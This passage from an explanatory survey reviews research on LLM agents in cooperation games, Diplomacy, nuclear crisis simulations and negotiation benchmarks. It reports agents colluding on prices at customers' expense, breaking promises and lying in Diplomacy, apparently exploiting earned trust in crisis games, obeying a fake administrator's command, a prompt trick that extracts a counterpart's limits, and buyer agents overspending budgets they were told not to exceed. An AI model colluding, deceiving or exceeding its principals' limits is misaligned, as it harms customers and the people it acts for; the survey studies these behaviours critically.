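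The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes. The users' agents played twenty-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Agents could not communicate, and they saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, never which ones. Each user then compared results with one randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer's choices if the peer had earned more. This went on for 2,000 generations, with a few random changes. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best:

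| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing the group-minded attitude, groups of 4 | Same, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish strategies took over in all three games when groups were large. Cooperators earn less than defectors in a mixed group. In groups of four, however, several cooperators sometimes end up together by chance, and they can earn so much that they are copied. This almost never happens in groups of 64.

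Group size also changed the incentives in the public goods game. The pot doubled, so a player who contributed 1 unit got back 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players in larger groups therefore had less incentive to contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of group size itself.

Welfare was high in the small common-pool game even though about 41% of users ended up with Gemini and a selfish prompt. Gemini's selfish strategies mostly preserved a small group's resource, as a selfish agent that plans ahead should. In groups of 64, even Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare when they played among themselves.

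Group size and anonymity may explain why these results differ from those of *CoopEval*, where selection brought repeated games close to full cooperation. Both experiments repeated their games, but *CoopEval*'s agents had only one or two partners and saw what each had done. In an anonymous group of 64, an agent can punish a defector only by defecting against everyone, including the 62 others who may have cooperated. Repetition can protect cooperation when agents know whom to punish and can do it without harming the rest. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need reputation, communication or limits on what agents may do. They present their simulation as a warning about where competition could lead, not as a forecast, since real users also have habits, loyalties and switching costs.

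### Perfect enforcement

The high scores for contracts depend on perfect enforcement, which no real market has. In *CoopEval*, the program records every action, identifies defectors with certainty, and transfers the points immediately. It also runs each mediator exactly as published. The laws that Rehm's agents wrote for their lake were also perfectly enforced.

Suppose a defector under this contract has to pay the 2 points only with probability q, because it sometimes hides its defection or refuses to pay. Against a cooperator, it can then expect 3 − 2q points, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperating earns more only if q is greater than 1/2. If enforcement works 40% of the time, a defector expects 2.2 points, so defecting is again the better choice. Raising the payment to 3 points would deter defection at any q above 1/3, but a larger penalty also does more damage when the enforcer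 punishes an innocent party.

The games also make contracts easy to write because each has a short list of possible actions with known payoffs. A contract for software or steel has to describe what counts as adequate work. Tewolde and colleagues add that payments cannot always make up for a loss, such as that of an object with sentimental value. *CoopEval* therefore shows that current agents can design and accept a useful contract when someone else guarantees it, but who could provide that guarantee between real principals is a separate problem.

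### Cooperation against outsiders

Some cooperation harms other people. Two shops that sell the same product are in a social dilemma, because both profit from high prices but each can win customers by undercutting the other. If they compete every day, the threat of a price war can keep prices high, just as the grim trigger sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This would count as a success if we measured only the shops' profits, even though their customers pay more.

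*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which simple algorithms that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also reach such prices, quickly and without instructions to collude. From the agents' behaviour, they identified concern about price wars as a contributing factor. They found similar results in auctions.

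*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports another form of collusion. Its agents chose how much of several products to supply, and the total supply of each product determined its price. The agents divided the products between them instead of competing in every market.

Regulators have a harder time preventing collusion that rests on repetition than collusion that rests on contracts, because courts can refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract but cannot stop competing firms from meeting repeatedly in the same market. Selection may make the problem worse, since an agent that keeps prices high without starting a price war earns more for the firm using it, which gives other firms a reason to adopt it.

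Regulators would also find it hard to prove intent from an agent's instructions. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless differences in prompt wording substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. A firm could therefore overcharge its customers without having asked its agent to do so.

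## Do agents keep their promises in Diplomacy and crisis simulations?

A program enforced the contracts in *CoopEval*, but many agreements have no enforcer. Two states that agree to leave a border region alone, for example, can rely only on each other's word. Researchers have put language-model agents in this position using the board game Diplomacy and simulated international crises.

### How Diplomacy works

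In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. They compete for supply centres, the regions that support armies and fleets, and the first player to hold 18 wins. Before each move, the players talk in private and can say whatever they like. They then submit written orders simultaneously, and the orders all take effect together.

Every unit is equally strong, so an attacker can dislodge a defender only if other units support the attack. Players therefore need allies. Suppose England offers to support a German fleet moving into Sweden. Germany agrees, but orders its fleet to attack England in Norway instead. England finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed, and no rule punishes Germany. Since only one player can win outright, most alliances eventually break down.

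### Cicero

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, at a human level. Its two main parts were a planning algorithm, which chose moves using models trained by trial and error, and a fairly small language model, trained on human games, which wrote messages to fit the planned moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) report in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

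To test news reports that Cicero was skilled at negotiation and trickery, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of it. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 by chance. Comparing players in the same position gives stronger evidence that Cicero played better. As Austria, for example, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

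Conversation contributed little to this success. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the researchers let three of the seven players send messages. Players who sent the most useful kind of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres than those who sent random messages from old games, and the true effect could easily be zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

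The researchers also compared what players said with what they did. They asked people to enter their planned moves before the talks began and recorded Cicero's plans at the same point. Software then translated the messages into moves. It counted a commitment as broken if a player announced a move but did not order it, and it counted a player as persuaded if they made a suggested move they had not already planned.

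| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its promises less often than human players did, perhaps because it wrote its messages to match moves it already intended to make. But the evidence is weak. The researchers used software to detect broken promises, and when they checked a sample, only about half of the cases it had flagged were real, and it had missed almost three in ten of the real ones. The comparison holds only if the software made similar mistakes with Cicero and with people.

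People nevertheless trusted Cicero less. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of their messages to each other. These players, unlike those in the league, knew from the start that a program was taking part, and the researchers suspect they expected it not to hold grudges. An agent that keeps its word may still have trouble making agreements if its partners do not believe it, or if they feel free to cheat it.

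### Counting broken promises

Cicero needed special training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness, which is software that lets ordinary language models play without that training. The harness describes the board in text, lists the legal orders and nearby enemies, and keeps a private diary for each agent. It also records how each agent regards every other power, on a scale from enemy to ally.

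To measure reliability, the researchers analysed eight games for each of four models, with the model always playing as France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from France's messages. If it found several candidates, it kept only the one it was most confident about. A second copy checked the next set of orders for whether France had kept the promise. It counted a promise as broken if France directly or indirectly violated it or failed to act on it.

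| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defensive, such as a non-aggression pact | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support another power's unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as the others, but this explains little of the gap, because Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises with Gemini's mix. Larger models were not clearly more reliable than smaller ones. All four models were more likely to break promises to their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game and rivals later.

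These rates cannot be compared directly with Cicero's much lower rate, because the two studies divided broken commitments by different totals. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, most of which promised nothing, while Duffy and colleagues divided by promises. Without human results on the second measure, we cannot tell whether the four models are less reliable than human players.

### Betrayal or clumsiness?

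Duffy and colleagues think the models understood the strategic drawbacks of their promises. On this view, the models kept promises that had few drawbacks, such as staying neutral, and broke the ones that limited their freedom.

Clumsy play would produce much the same pattern. A unit that does nothing keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to attack or give support. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time until the researchers revised its prompt. Support orders are also easy to get wrong, because they must name both the supporting unit and the move it supports. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and any unit whose order still failed after a retry held its position. In separate tests with another small model, support orders were especially likely to be invalid.

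Models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to attack or give support. Invalid orders alone cannot explain these rates, but invalid orders and passivity together might explain much of them. Broken promises of neutrality and non-aggression are better evidence of betrayal, because a player usually has to attack somebody to break such a promise. The models broke 10% to 49% of these, depending on the model and the type of promise.

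The judges add further uncertainty. When Duffy and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o assess the same 50 messages, the copies agreed 84% of the time. But if most answers are the same, judges will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.5 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 68% of the time. The judges' agreement was therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The judges were also copies of one model with slightly different settings, so they could make the same mistakes. A comparison with human judges would be a stronger check.

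The models' passivity was also easy to change. In the last of three revised prompts, the researchers told the agents that holding never wins and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France with this prompt, up from 3 of 10. The change could raise or lower the share of promises kept, because a more active agent would carry out more of the attacks it had promised but would also have more reason to break a pact. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's rate under another.

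o3 may have been held back by its good relations with other powers, which it kept even when it had a large army. Kimi-K2 did not. The two models scored about the same when players could talk, but o3 did clearly better when they could not. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, but this is only a guess because they did not track its promises.

### Talking an enemy round

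An agent might also abandon an agreement because another player persuades it to. Duffy and colleagues tested this by setting up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The agent playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve at least one relationship, using an assigned method. The researchers ran 20 trials of each method for each model playing Turkey, with Mistral-Small playing all the other powers.

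Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Duffy and colleagues also gave Turkey a fake administrator's command that ordered the recipient to obey. This worked 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies, and improved relationships more than twice as much as the best of the other methods. Even an honest agent can't be relied on to keep an agreement if it obeys such messages. The researchers tried these tricks on Mistral-Small, a small model that nobody had warned about them, and not on a stronger one.

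### Rules that reward peace

Standard Diplomacy is a harsh test of promise-keeping because a player who never betrays anyone will rarely win. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring so that players could gain from peace. The game lasts a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each year, players receive one point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of military units they keep. They try to maximise their own points, whatever the others get.

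A player with five centres and five units scores nothing. If it disbands three units, it earns 3 points a year, so everyone gains if everyone disarms. But a player can gain more by attacking its disarmed neighbours, unless the others can punish it. Suppose it keeps those three units for the first two years of a ten-year game, uses them to seize two centres, and then disbands them. It loses 6 points in the first two years but earns 2 extra points in each of the remaining eight, or 16 in total.

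In a simplified version of the game, the researchers proved that early disarmament can be an equilibrium if the other players join forces to take an attacker's centres. Disarming earlier earns all the players more points, but makes them depend more on being able to organise a response to an attack.

The agents stole far fewer supply centres under these rules than in standard Diplomacy, which shows how much their aggression depends on the scoring. This drop doesn't show that they became more trustworthy, because the rules made attacking less rewarding and the researchers did not track promises. When playing with copies of themselves, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 earned more than players who moved at random, while several weaker models did no better than random.

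The agents could not defend the peace they had made. The researchers added a player that behaved like the others until the others had disarmed or three years had passed. It then attacked, using a program trained for standard Diplomacy, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. One such player was enough to exploit the rest. The other agents left their supply centres undefended, failed to organise a joint response, and kept describing the attacker as peaceful long after the attacks began.

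The models dated from 2023, and the researchers could run only five games for each condition and one for each attacking player or pair. The weakness still matters for judging agreements between agents, because an agent that keeps its promises but cannot recognise or punish a breach gives its partners a reason to cheat.

### Simulated crises

Crisis simulations put agents in charge of rival states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents govern imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days, with all eight running on the same model. Each day, the agents could exchange messages and choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate language model described the consequences.

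All five models in the experiment, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even in a scenario that began without any conflict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. The experiment measured how violent the agents became, not whether they kept their word.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models and recorded both what they announced and what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action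 with a more extreme one, and only the leader who had chosen the original action knew the change was unintended.

Actions matched announcements about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched theirs in 72% to 75% of cases, and Gemini in only 50%. Claude's reliability depended on the stakes:

| Claude's action | Matched its announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
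| Conventional or low-level nuclear signalling | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle of the scale | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Top of the scale | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Some of Claude's written reasoning supports this, but the pattern is weaker than the table makes it look. The table appears to group turns by the action Claude took, and an extreme action is always more likely than a mild one to exceed what came before it. Accidents can account for only a small part of the difference, because they affected at most 15% of nuclear-level actions.

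It is also unclear whether a false announcement could deceive anyone immediately. Payne describes the announcements in one passage as a way to communicate within a turn, but elsewhere he says each leader saw the other's announcement only after both had acted. If the second description is right, an announcement could affect only the sender's reputation. Either way, the announcements were statements of intent between enemies, not promises made in return for something, so the 70% should not be read as a rate of kept agreements.

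### Trust, restraint and deadlines

Claude's opponents did not adjust much to its record. They rated its recent announcements highly credible in 51% of their assessments and not credible in 8%, although each leader could see whether the other's recent actions had matched its words. Gemini was less predictable at every level, and its opponents' ratings reflected this, with Gemini rated highly credible only 21% of the time.

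GPT-5.2 was the most trusted to follow through on its stated aims. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. But its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. As in Welfare Diplomacy, opponents exploited peaceful behaviour because it came without a believable threat to respond.

GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline, and won six of eight. The highest level it typically reached was threatening an opponent's cities, compared with moving nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline. In one deadline game, it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it announced multiple tactical nuclear strikes and chose to launch them, but an accident escalated them to full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing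 GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said.

Agents in Affonso's survey similarly stopped cooperating in the last round of a game. An agent's good record may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will act when a relationship is about to end. But Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because leaders in the games with deadlines were also told that they faced a first strike, the overthrow of their government or the total loss of a vital resource.

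The most alarming results also depend heavily on the rules. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no leader chose any of the eight concession options. Payne suggests that the models' training may have made them unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that concessions could only hurt the side making them. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, while peace earned no points. The scenarios also included warnings that leaders would lose their allies if they backed down, or that hesitation would mean annihilation, which added to the pressure.

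In reply to a related criticism, Payne argues that the Cold War framing cannot have dictated the models' choices, because they behaved very differently in the same circumstances. This explains well why GPT-5.2 and Claude differed in games without a deadline, but not why all three models refused to concede, which was the one thing they had in common and what the scoring rewarded. Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario is better evidence that models may escalate without such pressure, but it tested models from 2023. A version of Payne's game in which both sides could gain from a settlement would show whether newer models will make one and honour it.

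## How well do agents bargain with each other?

In most commercial negotiations, both sides gain from an agreement, unlike the rival leaders in Payne's crisis simulation. Researchers can measure how much of that possible gain the agents achieve. Agents reach a deal in nearly every negotiation in some experiments and in only about two-thirds in others, but the rate of agreement doesn't measure how well they bargain.

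### The range of acceptable prices

Suppose someone wants to sell a used chair. A furniture store will pay $40 for it, so the seller will not accept less. The store sells similar chairs for $120, so a buyer will not pay more. Any price between these limits leaves both better off than dealing with the store. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement, and its width, $80, is the surplus. At a price of $80, each side gains $40. At $110, the seller gains $70 and the buyer $10, but the total is still $80.

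Negotiating over a second issue can increase the surplus. Suppose the seller could deliver the chair at a cost of $10, and delivery is worth $30 to the buyer. Including delivery raises the surplus from $80 to $100. If they agree on $100 for the chair and delivery, each gains $50, $10 more than each gained at $80 without delivery. The seller has conceded on delivery and the buyer on price. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling, and an agent that haggles only over price will miss such gains.

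### Why private information blocks good deals

Neither side normally knows the other's limit. Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $40 to $120, and has to name one final price. These are the seller's prospects:

| Price | Chance that the buyer accepts | Seller's gain from a sale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 75% | $20 | $15 |
| $80 | 50% | $40 | $20 |
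| $100 | 25% | $60 | $15 |

The seller's best price is $80, but at that price half of all possible buyers walk away, even though they all value the chair more than the seller does. The seller loses these sales without making a mistake. Fixing the price at $40 would save them, but whoever wrote that rule would have to know the seller's limit.

When both limits are private, no rule solves the problem completely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller of a single item, under these conditions:

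- Each side knows its own value for the item but not the other's, and the two values are statistically independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their average gain, and each can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider puts money into the deal.

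Under these conditions, no set of rules can guarantee that a trade happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Buyers gain by understating their value and sellers by overstating their cost, and sometimes this leaves no price that both sides will accept.

The loss can be moderate. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible rules produce a trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. That prevents 44% of worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) cite the theorem in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* to put in context their finding that even the strongest agents miss some of the possible gains. An agent that misses some worthwhile trades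 may therefore be bargaining as well as anyone could.

### A tournament of prompts

The chair comes from a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held in February 2025 and described in the journal PNAS in 2026. The competition drew entrants from more than 40 countries and ran over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

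Each entrant wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate and tested it in a practice environment. The organisers ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini and told it to forget what it knew about negotiation and use only the entrant's advice. In the final round, each of the 197 agents negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, over the price of the chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts covered several issues, so logrolling was possible.

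The organisers scored each agent on how much value it claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, how few messages they needed, and what impression it made on its counterpart. The counterparts, also agents, rated that impression on a questionnaire designed for people.

In each scenario, between 31% and 37% of negotiations ended without a deal. When agents did agree on a contract, its joint value varied fairly little, so how good the results were depended mainly on whether the agents reached a deal.

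This helps to explain the competition's best-known finding, that warm agents did better. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance, meaning how firmly it pressed the agent's own interests. The table shows the average change in an agent's own result associated with a 50-point increase in either rating, calculated from the organisers' estimates. Contract results are in points, with a maximum of 3,500 and a score of 500 for an agent that made no deal.

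| | 50 points warmer, all negotiations | 50 points warmer, deals only | 50 points more dominant, all negotiations | 50 points more dominant, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 | −33 | +26 (n.s.) | +28 |
| Rental | +226 | −90 | −17 (n.s.) | +10 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically distinguishable from zero)

Warm agents settled for slightly worse terms in the contract negotiations but closed enough extra deals to do better overall. Part of the difference in terms may arise because warm agents also reach deals in difficult negotiations where cold agents would fail, which would lower the warm agents' average. Dominance improved deal terms in two of the three scenarios.

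These effects are small. Warmth and dominance together account for about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned. The organisers also did not assign warmth at random, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. For example, one entry that scored zero for both warmth and dominance consisted of the instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible".

Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had expected ruthlessness to win. Those who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant for the second. An agent called The Art of the Deal, which was instructed to lie and threaten, refused to sell the chair for less than $140, and the buyer left for the store. Therapist 2.0, which scored high on both warmth and dominance, asked sympathetic questions and used the answers to its own advantage. It sold the chair with a small cushion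 for $126 to a buyer who could have bought a similar chair for $120. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

Other successful tactics would be hard for human negotiators to use, or hard to use against them. NegoMate, the overall winner, wrote a long private analysis of its aims, its limits and its counterpart's likely priorities. A human negotiator could do the same, but not before each of several hundred negotiations.

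Inject+Voss asked its counterparts to list their first, second and final offers, and assured them that it would not see the answers. In one negotiation the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss accepted $120, which left the buyer no gain. It came second for value claimed but in the bottom 12% for the impression it made. Because the tournament's meetings were one-off, the bad impression lost it only competition points, whereas a real supplier might not return. The trick resembles the fake administrator's command that worked on Mistral-Small in Diplomacy, and both worked on small models from 2024.

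### Nearly every deal, but late

Newer models with neutral prompts reach agreement far more often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and payment in a supply contract. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The prompts gave the profit formulas, the probabilities and the cost of delay, but no advice on what to offer.

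Liang and Xu's agents closed 98.9% of the deals and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. They were slower than players in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and correctly updates those beliefs from the other's offers. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

Economists represent the cost of waiting by a discount factor δ, the share of a deal's value that survives each extra round. A surplus S agreed in round t is then worth

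δ^(t−1) × S

If δ is 0.85, a surplus worth 100 in the first round is worth 85 in the second and 72 in the third. Agents that always agreed in the third round, on terms that maximize the surplus, would have a perfect deal rate but lose 28% of the surplus to delay. Agents that agreed in the first round three times out of four, and otherwise in the second, would keep about 96%.

Liang and Xu found that their agents lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on how patient the two sides were. Whether this matters to a principal depends on how much value is lost per round in practice. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and the researchers describe their discounting of later deals as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses. The discounting would be realistic where a person has to approve each offer or where goods lose value during the negotiation. The agents responded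 to it somewhat, since they bargained for longer when the prompt did not mention it.

The most capable models found 98.9% of the surplus before counting delay, against 91.0% for the least capable, but they took 3.25 rounds rather than 2.75. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.85 per round, the extra half-round would cancel nearly all of this advantage. More importantly, the least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. A firm that uses a cheap model would need software to check every contract for a loss before the agent could sign.

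Capability predicted less reliably how the agents divided the surplus. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' best models negotiated with each other, Gemini got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen got 27% as a seller. A company that used the same Qwen model for both roles might therefore do well when buying and badly when selling.

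Patience had the largest effect on the division, as bargaining theory predicts, because the side that loses less by waiting can hold out for better terms. The discount factors in the prompts explained 90% of the variation that the experiment produced. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can instruct an agent to act more patient than the principal is. But in their experiment, each agent knew the other's stated patience. A real opponent would have little reason to believe such a statement, so the tactic may gain less in practice.

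### What the deal rate leaves out

A deal rate counts bad deals as successes. In 2024, Davidson and colleagues found that models often accepted dominated offers, meaning offers worse than another option they had. The most capable models in the supply-chain study captured almost all of the surplus and never accepted a loss. This suggests progress, but it also means that a profitable deal must nearly always have been available, so the study rarely tested whether agents can recognise when no good deal exists. Bergemann and colleagues report that frontier models still sometimes accept losses and fail to walk away when the buyer's limit is below the seller's.

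TERMS-Bench tests this directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, replaced the second agent with a simulated counterpart. The researchers know its price limit, its urgency and how aggressive it is, but the agent has to infer them from its offers and messages. In some episodes no price suits both sides, and any agreement counts as a failure. Where a deal is possible, the benchmark splits the agent's result into two parts:

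share of surplus captured = deal rate × average share in the deals it closes

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that measures both how often an agent closes a deal and how much of the surplus it gets. An agent that closes every deal and gets 40% of the surplus does as well overall as one that closes 80% and gets 50%, but the two need different improvements. The benchmark also records how often an agent breaks the rules and how accurately it judges its counterpart. Researchers can then tell the agent the truth about its counterpart, and if its results don't improve, the problem is how it uses information. The leading models closed almost every possible deal but differed in how much surplus they captured, how well they read the other side and how reliably they followed the rules.

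Buyers may also want something other than a low price. AgoraBench, which Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduced, puts agents into nine kinds of market, including a monopoly and markets where either side may lie about the product. It scores buyers with this formula:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × bargaining power + 1.10 × match

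Surplus is how far the price falls below the buyer's limit, and bargaining power is how far it falls below the seller's opening price. Both are fractions of the largest possible fall. Match is how closely the goods resemble what the buyer wanted. The researchers chose the formula's weights to fit the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. The formula ranks the preferred negotiation higher in about 80% of pairs, compared with 68% for profit alone.

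GPT-3.5-turbo closed the most deals, at 88.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest MERIT score despite closing only 80.3%. These models are old. MERIT also rewards a buyer twice for a lower price, through surplus and through bargaining power, even though a lower price only moves money from the seller to the buyer and adds nothing to their joint gain.

Oh and colleagues also noticed that small models bargain inconsistently. A GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480. People rarely withdraw a concession like this. In the MIT competition, which used the same model, one buyer offered $80 for the chair, then $100, then $90, then $100 again. Some of the failed negotiations there may have been due more to the model's poor haggling than to the entrants' prompts.

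### Can training or better rules help?

Oh and colleagues report that models bargained better and closed more deals when they received feedback based on MERIT, either in the prompt or through further training. Bergemann and colleagues had more mixed results training two small Qwen3 models. They first trained the models to imitate example negotiations (supervised training), which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. They then had the models practise against a fixed opponent and rewarded good results (reinforcement learning). Deal rates recovered, but the models lost some of the surplus they had gained.

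The researchers trace this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so a model trained on it learns to close deals. They suggest explicitly penalizing loss-making deals, using more varied opponents, and teaching a model to respect its limits before teaching it to seek a better price.

An agent can both close deals and get good terms. Bergemann and colleagues also held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, and the same model came first on both measures. As a seller, it started with a price far above its cost and then lowered it gradually. A seller who asks $110 for the chair, then $90, then $70 can charge a keen buyer more and still sell to a reluctant one. The most accommodating model did worst as a buyer on both measures.

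This is compatible with the MIT finding about warmth, because an agent can be warm in manner without making accommodating offers. Therapist 2.0, for example, had instructions to be endlessly sympathetic and to open with an extreme price. Conceding slowly can delay agreement, though, and the tournament's scoring didn't penalize delay. In the supply-chain study, an agent that conceded slowly could have lost much of what it gained.

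Setting rules for the conversation is an alternative to training. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, required agents to exchange offers in a fixed format. Both models they tested then reached agreement every time, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. Each condition had 30 trials, so the improvement amounts to one or two more agreements per model.

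Their auction experiment is more informative. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding its true value is provably the best strategy whatever the others do. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other model's bids were close to its true value but matched it exactly only once, although the item still always went to the bidder who valued it most.

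## Do agents serve the people they act for?

Two agents can reach a deal that captures the whole surplus and still leave one of their principals badly off. One agent may have misread or exceeded its instructions, for example by buying the wrong item or spending more than its principal allowed. Or it may have followed its instructions and still got a poor price because the other side had a stronger agent. A principal can often catch overspending by checking the deal against the instructions, but a poor price is harder to notice because it doesn't violate them.

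### Going over budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for both problems. They collected 100 real products, from electronics to houses, with their retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate what each cost the seller. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its budget, and the seller's agent also knew the cost. Nine models negotiated in both roles over 50 of the products, for up to 30 rounds.

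Each pair of agents bargained over each product at five different budgets. The highest was 20% above the retail price and the lowest was 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget no deal could suit both sides, so the right choice was to walk away. The prompts told buyers never to exceed the budget and sellers never to sell below cost. The table gives the share of all negotiations in which they did so anyway:

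| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Buyer agents overspent only at the three budgets below the retail price, where Qwen2.5-7B went over in about one negotiation in five. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from the study. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a 10% discount and bought it for $900, which was $400 more than the buyer intended.

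Better negotiators generally made fewer of these mistakes, but o3, the strongest negotiator overall, overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Some of the breaches may be measurement errors, because GPT-4o decided from the messages when the buyer had accepted.

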